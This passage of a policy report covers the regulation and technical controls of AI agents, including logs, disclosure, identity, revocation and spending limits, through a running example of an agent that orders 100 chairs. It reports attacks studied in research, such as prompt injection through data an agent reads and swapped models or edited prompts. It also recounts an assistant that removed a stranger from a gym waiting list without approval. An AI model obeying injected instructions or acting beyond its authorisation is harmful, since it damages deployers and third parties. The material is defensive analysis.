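Most of the tools described so far are voluntary. The European Union now requires agents to disclose that they are AI, and from December 2027 it will require some agents to keep logs. But none of the instruments in the table requires anyone to sign an agent's log or to give an agent an ID that outsiders can check.

| Instrument | Status on 5 December 2026 | Property it seeks |
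|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law, but the logging duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Traceability |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Binding since 2 August 2026, with non-binding guidelines | Disclosure |
| NIST's agent identity project | Planned; its guides will be voluntary | Access control and traceability |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework and security addendum | Voluntary | Safety, access control and human accountability |
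| China's labelling and registration rules | Binding | Disclosure and traceability to a provider |

### Which agents must keep logs

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and the safety components of certain products in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Neither list covers buying office furniture, so the duties would almost certainly not apply to the agent that ordered 100 chairs. They would normally apply if the same software company sold the firm an agent that shortlists job applicants.

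The Act divides the work between a provider and a deployer. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Here that is the software company, even though another company trained the model. The firm is the deployer, because it uses the agent under its own authority. Three articles then apply:

- Under Article 12, the provider must build the agent so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
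- Under Article 19, the provider must keep those logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them.
- Under Article 26, the deployer must keep the logs that it controls for at least six months, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* explains.

The condition about control matters a good deal for agents. If the hiring agent runs on the software company's servers, the firm may control no logs. In a dispute, the only log would then belong to the company the firm is complaining about. A regulator can demand that log under Article 21, but the firm would need a clause in its contract to get it.

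Six months is also short for a legal dispute. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, both companies may have lawfully deleted their logs. Keeping the logs for years would preserve the evidence, but the companies would also be storing personal data about every applicant, which data protection law may require them to delete sooner.

### What the logs must contain

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying when it may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. For most systems, the text doesn't list required fields, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

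Remote biometric identification systems, such as those that look for a face in a crowd, are the exception. Their logs must contain at least:

- the date and time when each use started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item would be useful for agents too. An equivalent rule for purchasing would require the log to name the manager who approved the order for 100 chairs.

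Other providers can follow the appliedAI Institute's recommendations to log information about each run of the model and to give datasets and training runs unique identifiers. An investigator could then trace a bad decision back to the data used to build the model, as long as the provider had kept the identifiers consistent.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that such logs are not enough where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Logs usually contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really carried out. In the chair case, a typical log might show an instruction for 10 chairs and an order for 100, but not who chose the €20,000 limit or whether anyone had thought about it.

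The paper calls ordinary logs "conformance-insufficient". That may overstate the law, since Article 12 requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. The practical argument is better. The logs are partly meant to identify risky situations, and a list of tool calls won't show that a manager approved 300 requests without reading them.

### No duty to sign the log

Article 12 doesn't mention signatures, digests or any other protection against later changes. A provider could apparently comply by keeping the log in an ordinary database that its own staff can edit. The duty will therefore improve traceability where a company is honest but disorganised, which is probably the more common problem, but it will do much less where a company has a reason to alter the log.

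Computation was not much of an obstacle to asking for more, since a Merkle tree needs little of it. Finding an outsider to keep the summaries is harder.

Two other EU laws offer partial protection. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers many software products, will require manufacturers to protect stored data against changes that the user hasn't authorised. This should help against an intruder, but not against a user who authorises the change. Under the EU's regulation on electronic identification, courts must presume that records in a "qualified electronic ledger" are unaltered and in the correct order, unless someone shows otherwise. A company could choose to keep its agent's log in such a ledger. Like a hash chain, the presumption doesn't cover whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

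The technical standards that will fill in the AI Act's general requirements are late, and they could still recommend tamper-evident logs.

### The postponed dates

The logging duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, moved the start to 2 December 2027. The new date for Annex I products is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to missing standards and to member states that had not yet set up their authorities.

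Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit on the market is enough, so if the software company sells its hiring agent to a single customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the logging rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption suits a lift better than an agent, because a lift's design stays the same for years, while the software company may replace the agent's model, rewrite its prompt or connect it to a new tool every few weeks. Any of these changes could alter the agent's behaviour more than a redesign would alter a lift's, and the regulation doesn't specify which count as significant. A company that wants to avoid the logging duties has an incentive to launch early and describe every later change as minor.

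The amendment may also narrow the duties for some Annex I products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other EU product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit Articles 12 and 19 in those cases. It can't limit Article 26 this way, so deployers would still have to keep their logs, although they can only keep what the product records.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

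Article 50 has applied since 2 August, and it covers many more agents because it isn't restricted to high-risk systems. A provider whose system interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission and national authorities gained powers to enforce most of the Act on the same day (European Commission, 2026). A breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

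The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50 of the EU AI Act to agents. In the Commission's view, an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The second requirement goes further than Article 50, which refers only to interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and a court might not accept this reading, but a supplier would find it more useful to know who the agent acts for than to know that it is artificial.

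How much the purchasing agent has to disclose depends on who receives its messages:

| Who receives the message | Must the agent disclose that it is AI? |
|---|---|
| The manager who gives it instructions | Perhaps not: the guidelines treat an internal procurement assistant for trained staff as an obvious case |
| A sales clerk at the supplier, by email | Yes, and under the guidelines it should also name the firm |
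| The supplier's own purchasing-system agent | No, if the output isn't meant to reach a person |
| Ordering software whose output a clerk later reads | Unclear |

Providers often can't know in advance which of these situations will arise, so the Commission wants them to design agents that disclose themselves wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. It also wants an agent to identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

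A person has to be able to notice the disclosure. The guidelines rule out relying only on a machine-readable mark, so a Web Bot Auth signature would not satisfy the duty towards the sales clerk, but a sentence at the top of the email would. Anyone can write such a sentence, including a fraudster who names a reputable firm. Article 50 therefore secures disclosure from honest agents, but authentication requires other tools.

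The Commission suggests combining the two, for example with an agent that discloses its identity "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner". A footnote mentions EU Digital Identity Wallets and the proposed European Business Wallets, which could hold signed statements about an agent's identity and authorisations. The clerk would read the notice while the supplier's software checked the credential. This is one of several ways to comply.

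Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. This duty has covered older systems since 2 December 2026. The mark can show that AI wrote a message but need not show which agent sent it or for whom.

The guidelines state that compliance with Article 50 does not indicate that the use of a system or its output is lawful under the AI Act. A hiring agent that tells every applicant it is an AI may still break the rules for high-risk systems.

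### May an agent hide from a website?

Article 50 protects people, so it probably doesn't require an agent to identify itself to a shop's web server. In the United States, Amazon's case against Perplexity has tested whether an agent breaks anti-hacking law by staying anonymous. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

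The district court found in March that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, even if customers had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit instead treated the customer as the one accessing Amazon's computers, as the section on responsibility explained. According to its opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

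Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on how the anti-hacking law applies to agents. The ruling is provisional because the judges were deciding whether to stop the assistant while the case continued. Retail Insight Network reports that they thought the public interest and the balance of harm also favoured Perplexity. They sent the case back to the district court, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

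In the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, an assistant built like Comet's probably doesn't break the federal anti-hacking law for now merely by omitting a label. But a shop's terms of service can still require agents to identify themselves. California has also prohibited certain deceptive uses of bots since 2019, including misleading someone about a bot's artificial identity to get them to buy something. That law requires an intent to mislead, so an agent that merely sends no label may not break it.

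Even if Amazon eventually wins, it would get disclosure only from companies that obey the court. The label Amazon wanted was a user-agent string, which is easy to fake.

### What NIST is working on

In the United States, NIST has so far asked questions about agent identity and set no requirements. Booth and colleagues took comments on their concept paper until 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. NIST scheduled a conference session for 10 November on what it had learnt from the responses. In August, Fisher and Galluzzo argued in a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), that agentic AI needs a strong identity foundation.

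The project would build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. Booth and colleagues propose five areas:

- telling agents apart from people;
- deciding what each agent may do;
- linking an agent to the user it acts for;
- linking logged actions to the agent that took them;
- tracking where prompts and other input data came from.

The first four are about access control and traceability, and existing standards can supply much of both. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, the paper considers SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. This would help the firm close a retired agent's accounts at every supplier. The paper also considers Next Generation Access Control, which lets access rules change in response to events. The firm might use it to suspend an agent's right to place orders as soon as the agent reads an untrusted web page.

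The fifth area could do the most to prevent the mistaken order for 100 chairs. If the agent's software had a record that "10" came from the manager and "100" came from a web page, it could stop and ask. But the identity standards that Booth and colleagues list don't record where each part of a prompt came from, and a model mixes its sources when it writes an answer. This part of the project will probably need new techniques as well as better use of existing ones.

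Booth and colleagues ask how agents can record "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Cryptography can reveal changes to a record of actions, but nobody has a comparable way to verify a record of intent.

The paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources out of the initial effort. The firm could use the resulting guide to control its own purchasing agent, but the guide would be little help to the chair supplier, which receives orders from agents it doesn't run. NIST also says that each organisation remains responsible for assessing its own risks before adopting any measure.

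NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It imposes no duties on companies, and any resulting standards will be voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, in which identity is one of several controls. Under the framework, organisations should first limit what an agent can reach and do, then make named people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and tell users how to use it properly. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and an agent that acts for a user should have no more authority than that user.

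The framework acknowledges that the fixed permissions in today's authorisation systems are a poor fit for agents whose needs change during a task. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, can make human approval less useful than it looks.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency opened a draft of its addendum on securing agentic AI for consultation in October 2025. The addendum advises organisations to map each step of an agent's work, look for places where an attacker could interfere, and choose controls for those places. For example, an attacker could interfere with the purchasing agent when it reads an outside web page.

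Of the instruments here, these come closest to addressing safety, because they don't rely on identity to provide it. A firm that followed them would probably have set a lower limit and required approval for unusually large orders, either of which could have stopped the order for 100 chairs. But they are voluntary, and a supplier in another country can't easily tell whether its customer followed them.

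### Labels and registration in China

China's rules are binding but mostly cover content and services. Since September 2025, online services have had to give AI-generated content both a label that people can see or hear and a label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. A provider may leave out the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then log who received the content and keep that log for at least six months.

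These labels can help an investigator trace a file to the service that produced it. They are less useful for an agent's order, because the metadata normally disappears when software copies the text into an order form. The rules forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, but unlike a signature, a legal ban doesn't help the supplier's software detect a forgery.

Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Apps built on a registered model are supposed to display the model's name and registration number. This gives the authorities a company to contact and some control over which services reach the public. But the number covers a whole service, so thousands of customers' agents could share it. It can't be used to identify which agent sent an order or who told the agent to send it.

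## How can regulators and deployers avoid relying on these tools for too much?

A company can sign every log entry and give every agent an ID and still be unable to explain an order or stop a misbehaving agent. Regulators would therefore usually do better to require a result, such as cutting off a revoked agent within minutes, and test whether companies achieve it. Deployers can write the same tests into their contracts, but they should spend first on limits that work even when every credential is valid.

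### Require a result and test it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written a rule of this kind for tracing contaminated food. Its *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* requires companies that handle listed foods to record specified details whenever they pack, ship, receive or transform those foods. They must normally hand over the records within 24 hours of a request. Companies may keep the records on paper. They may have to supply a sortable spreadsheet during an outbreak, but they don't have to use the FDA's template.

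A similar rule for agents could give deployers 24 hours to produce the records needed to reconstruct any transaction an investigator picks. For the order for 100 chairs, those records would be the instruction, the agent's authority, the pages it had read, any approval and the order itself. A deployer that had kept a perfect chain of digests but deleted the text would not comply.

| Required result | How to test it | What would not be enough |
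|---|---|---|
| An investigator can reconstruct a transaction within a day | Pick past orders at random and ask for the records | A signed log without the instruction |
| A revoked agent loses access within five minutes | Revoke a test agent while it keeps trying to place orders | A message confirming that the notice arrived |
| An agent cannot exceed its spending limit | Send one order above the limit, then many just below it | A signed credential that states the limit |
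| An agent's ID leads to a company that answers complaints | Send test complaints to a sample of companies | A valid signature |

Such rules can take a long time to start. The food rule was due to apply from January 2026, but in *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025) the FDA proposed delaying it by 30 months because of concerns about how much time companies would need. Congress has since told the FDA not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028. Starting is difficult partly because food companies have to pass information to one another, so the FDA wants them all to start on the same date. A rule for agents would face the same problem, because the firm, the software company and the supplier each hold part of the record.

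### Does revocation reach every gateway?

Website certificate issuers already have to practise revocation. In July 2025 they and the browser makers voted to require every issuer to test its plan for mass revocation once a year. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) records 29 issuers in favour and none against. Entrust, which had been reluctant to replace its own faulty certificates, abstained. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* adds a check by outside assessors that issuers test their plans regularly and learn from the results.

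A draft for the same Mozilla policy, *MRSP 3.0*, proposed that each issuer revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days every year. Repeated delays in real revocations could have gotten an issuer removed from Mozilla's list of trusted issuers. Thirty is a fairly small sample, so even if all 30 revocations succeed, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% would fail. Five days would also be far too slow for an agent that can place an order every ten seconds.

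A badly designed drill can pass even when revocation has failed. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) placed eight gateways between test calls and the tools those calls would use. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four of the gateways. When the researchers blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked successful to the sender. But the four gateways behind it let through 112 of 225 calls, and every one of those calls changed a file or a database. With the link working, none got through. About half the calls got through because half the gateways were cut off, so the figure doesn't show how often revocation fails in practice.

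They also revoked an AI agent's access in the middle of its tasks. Across 20 runs in which the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls, all of which the gateways refused. Across 20 runs in which the revocation reached only the receiver, the agent made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes.

Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only if every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed it and the protected files and databases show no forbidden changes during a fixed period. The chair-buying firm could apply this by revoking a test agent, letting it keep trying to place orders, and asking the supplier whether any arrived. The list has to be complete, because the drill can't detect a gateway that was left off it.

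With only a time limit, a fast agent may also do a lot of damage before its credential expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) shows that a cap on the number of uses limits the damage however fast the agent works. At one order every ten seconds, a five-minute credential allows 30 orders, which would total €59,400 if each came to €1,980. If the credential worked for only five orders, the total would be at most €9,900. A regulator could set the limit in actions or euros as well as minutes.

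The supplier could also check each credential online, which is worth the delay in most cases according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). The supplier would have to decide beforehand whether to accept orders when the checking service is offline.

### Keep identity rules apart from safety approval

If a regulator keeps a register of agents, it should call them "registered", not "approved". Whether an agent may do risky work should be a separate decision, based on tests of that agent with its own tools and limits. Many people took the browser padlock to mean a site was safe, and they would probably read a "registered agent" badge the same way.

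For the same reason, holding a credential should not by itself give a company a safe harbour, which is legal protection for anyone who meets a stated condition. Otherwise the software company could give its agent an ID, leave it with a needlessly high limit, and use the ID to avoid liability when 100 chairs arrive. A court could still accept tested limits and successful drills as evidence that the company had taken care.

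Even careful official guidance can recommend a tool for something it cannot do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates, "to ensure non-repudiation". Mutual TLS is a good way for the supplier to check which program it is connected to. But the two ends share the keys that protect their messages, so the supplier's recording of the connection would not prove to a court what the firm's agent had sent. The agent would have to sign the order to provide that proof. A regulator that copied the recommendation into law could end up requiring mutual TLS where signed orders are needed.

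Issuers should also be accountable for what they certify. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced rules, in force since July, meant to make certificate issuers' operations easier to understand and audit. A rule for issuers of agent IDs could go further and require them to publish what they check, revoke false IDs within a set time, and pay for losses when they skip a check. Payments would probably need a cap, because an issuer facing unlimited claims might turn away small deployers and leave the market to a few large ones.

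Deployers' duties should grow with the stakes. The FDA's food traceability rule, for example, covers only listed foods, and the agency can waive requirements that would cause economic hardship. An agent that only compares chair prices may need no ID. One that can spend €2,000 needs an enforced spending limit and usable records, and one that can move millions should also undergo outside testing. The regulator should consider the combined authority of all of a deployer's agents. Otherwise, a deployer could avoid the stricter duties by splitting a large budget among many agents.

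### The case for naming a standard

Some companies have good reasons to prefer that a regulator name a technical standard rather than a required result. A small software company can buy a product that follows a standard, but it may not know whether its records would satisfy an investigator. An inspector can check a file format automatically and treat every company alike. If each deployer chooses its own way to achieve the result, the chair supplier may have to handle a dozen incompatible credentials.

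Unclear requirements are also hard to enforce. In November 2026, the CA/Browser Forum dropped a rule requiring issuers of email certificates to record the version number of the method they used to check an applicant, because the number was unclear and the rule "can't be enforced". The rule was already very specific, so the example is also some evidence that specific requirements can be hard to enforce. The replacement rule lists the facts an auditor needs to work out which requirements applied.

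Standards named in law also become outdated. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that AI laws become too specific in areas where the technology has changed, and provide too little detail on newer matters such as agents' tools. A law that named a signature algorithm a year ago might already need changing, given the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December.

A regulator can get most of both benefits by requiring the result and listing a standard as one accepted way to achieve it. Companies that follow the standard would still have to pass the test. The project that Booth and colleagues propose at NIST could supply worked examples without requiring anyone to use a particular product. The argument for a compulsory standard is strongest for the formats companies use to exchange data, such as the format of a purchase order's signature, because a shared format is part of the required result.

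### Which attacks did Agent Trust Infrastructure stop?

Few designers of agent identity systems measure how many attacks each part stops. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, did this for a system with five layers:

1. **Identity** requires every request to carry a signature from the agent's key.
2. **Trust** requires a current certificate from the agent's own organisation, which must belong to the group and not be revoked.
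3. **Attestation** compares the running model, tools and system prompt with approved versions.
4. **Policy** checks every attempt to read or change a database.
5. **Accountability** records allowed actions in a signed hash chain, but blocks nothing.

They built a simulation of eight organisations with university offices such as admissions and financial aid, and ran the attacks on two of them. They tried 14 attacks, each in five wordings, on five language models, ran every combination three times, and repeated the tests as they added layers. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had been stopped. The table shows some of the results. The percentages in its last two rows compare no defence with all four blocking layers.

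| Attack | Layer aimed at it | Stopped without the layer | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no key asks for a student's record | Identity | 20% | 100% |
| An impostor shows a certificate from an unknown issuer | Trust | 56% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the model | Attestation | 0% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | Attestation | 27% | 100% |
| Someone submits a processed transaction again | Policy | 15% | 75% |
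| One organisation tells another to change its records | Policy | 16% | 71% |
| Data that the agent reads contains hidden instructions | None | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | None, but the log flags it | 31% | 32% |

With the layers, the average share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% across all 14 attacks. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the layers as without them (92% and 91%), and the checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request. The average depends on which attacks the researchers chose, so a company should not expect to stop 84% of real ones. If its attackers all used prompt injection, the figure would be 52%. That is no real improvement, because results for attacks that no layer targeted also moved by 10 to 25 points between runs.

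The results also varied by model. Two of the five never resisted the prompt injection, while another resisted it 93% of the time. All five are small or old by current standards, so today's models might refuse more of these attacks unaided. The checks that reached 100% should depend much less on the model, because ordinary code carries them out.

Nguyen and Husain state which of their claims they did not measure. For three of the attacks, including the edited prompt, they tested only the undefended system and the layer that should stop the attack, and inferred the other results. Without those three attacks, the average rose from 40% to 80%. They also argue, but did not test, that a copied certificate is useless without its key. A thief who also has the key would pass until someone revoked the agent, and they tested revoking only a whole organisation. They expect the results to hold on all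 six software frameworks their system supports, but ran the attacks on only two.

The simulation ran as one program, so no signature crossed a network and attestation used no special hardware. In the installable version, the agent's own host reports what the agent is running, and someone who controls the host can falsify the report. Checks on the log detected changed entries but missed deletions from the end, because nothing outside the log recorded how long it should be.

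The order for 100 chairs would have passed the first three layers, because it came from a known agent with a valid certificate and its approved model and prompt. The policy layer would have refused it, but it would have refused an order for 10 chairs too, because it blocks every change that one organisation tries to make to another's records. A supplier that wants outside orders would have to relax this rule. The order for 100 chairs would then pass unless the supplier added a spending limit, because neither of the layer's other two rules concerns money.

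### Six questions for a vendor

A deployer that is about to buy an agent, or a tool for controlling one, could ask:

1. **Who measured this claim, and when?** "Attested" may mean that a processor measured the software this morning or that an employee filled in a form last year.
2. **What happens if someone steals the key?** The vendor should know how many orders a thief could place before every service refused the key, and should have tested it.
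3. **What enforces the agent's limits?** If the answer is the prompt, a web page may be able to change them.
4. **Which changes require a new approval?** *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to payments. An outside tool's description can also change without any update to the agent's own code.
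5. **Who can edit or delete the log, and can we keep our own copy?** The contract should guarantee the copy even during a dispute.
6. **Which attacks did you test, on which models, and how many succeeded?** An average says little without the list of attacks, and a result on one model may not hold on another.

A vendor that can't answer some of these questions may still have a useful product, but the buyer should give the agent less authority until the buyer has run the missing tests.

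### Limits, approvals and logs

The national agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They describe a purchasing agent that can reach a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action happened under the agent's own identity. Limiting the agent to ordering office furniture would have helped more than a better signature, because the agent would then have been unable to change contracts.

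Spending limits don't prevent harm that costs no money. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses an ABC News report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The gym's system should have refused the request no matter who sent it. Deployers should also have a person approve any action that is hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions those are.

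Making an action reversible often takes less work than having someone approve it. If the supplier holds large orders until the next morning, the firm can cancel a mistaken order without checking every one in advance. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also recommends ways to stop an agent quickly and restore the last safe state, though restoring a database won't undo physical actions such as the dispatch of a lorry.

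The agent should have no write access to its log. Separate software should record what the agent reads and does, and deleting entries should require a person's approval. When a firm revokes an agent, it should keep the agent's records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that cutting off access does not also erase the evidence.

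The firm should run its revocation drill on the routes people tend to forget, including refresh tokens, sub-agents, saved permissions and open browser sessions. For a reconstruction drill, someone outside the purchasing team could pick five old orders and try to explain each within a day. The tester should first alter the log entry for one of the five in a practice copy, to see whether anyone compares it with the supplier's receipt.

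### The chair order with better controls

Suppose a hostile web page caused the mistake and the firm could start again. This time the supplier's service enforces limits of €2,000 per order and €4,000 per day. A manager must approve the exact quantity and price of any larger order, and the supplier holds that order until the next morning. The firm keeps its own copy of the log.

At 10:05 the agent again orders 100 chairs for €18,000. The supplier's service refuses the order and asks for approval. The manager sees that the order is for 100 chairs instead of the 10 in the instruction, and rejects it. If the manager instead approves it without checking, a colleague who reads the confirmation that afternoon can still cancel it.

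| Control | Effect on the order for 100 chairs |
|---|---|
| The €2,000 limit | Would have stopped it |
| Approval of the exact order | Would have stopped it, if the manager noticed the quantity |
| The overnight delay | Would have let the firm cancel it, if anyone noticed in time |
| A full log that the agent cannot edit | Would only have explained it |
| A signed receipt from the supplier | Would only have settled what the agent ordered |
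| Workload identity | Would only have made key theft a less likely explanation |
| A carefully checked company credential | No difference, because the firm was genuine |
| A signed model file | No difference, because the model was genuine |
| Faster revocation | No difference to this order, though it could have prevented later ones |

Whether these tools could have stopped the order depends on what caused it. If a thief had copied the key, a short-lived credential or faster revocation might have stopped the order, and if someone had swapped the model, attestation might have stopped it.

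Under the new controls, when the firm really needs 100 chairs, somebody has to approve the order and wait a day for it. A hijacked agent could still buy ten bad chairs for €1,999 and do it again that afternoon. The firm should therefore base its daily limit on how much it could afford to lose before someone noticed.
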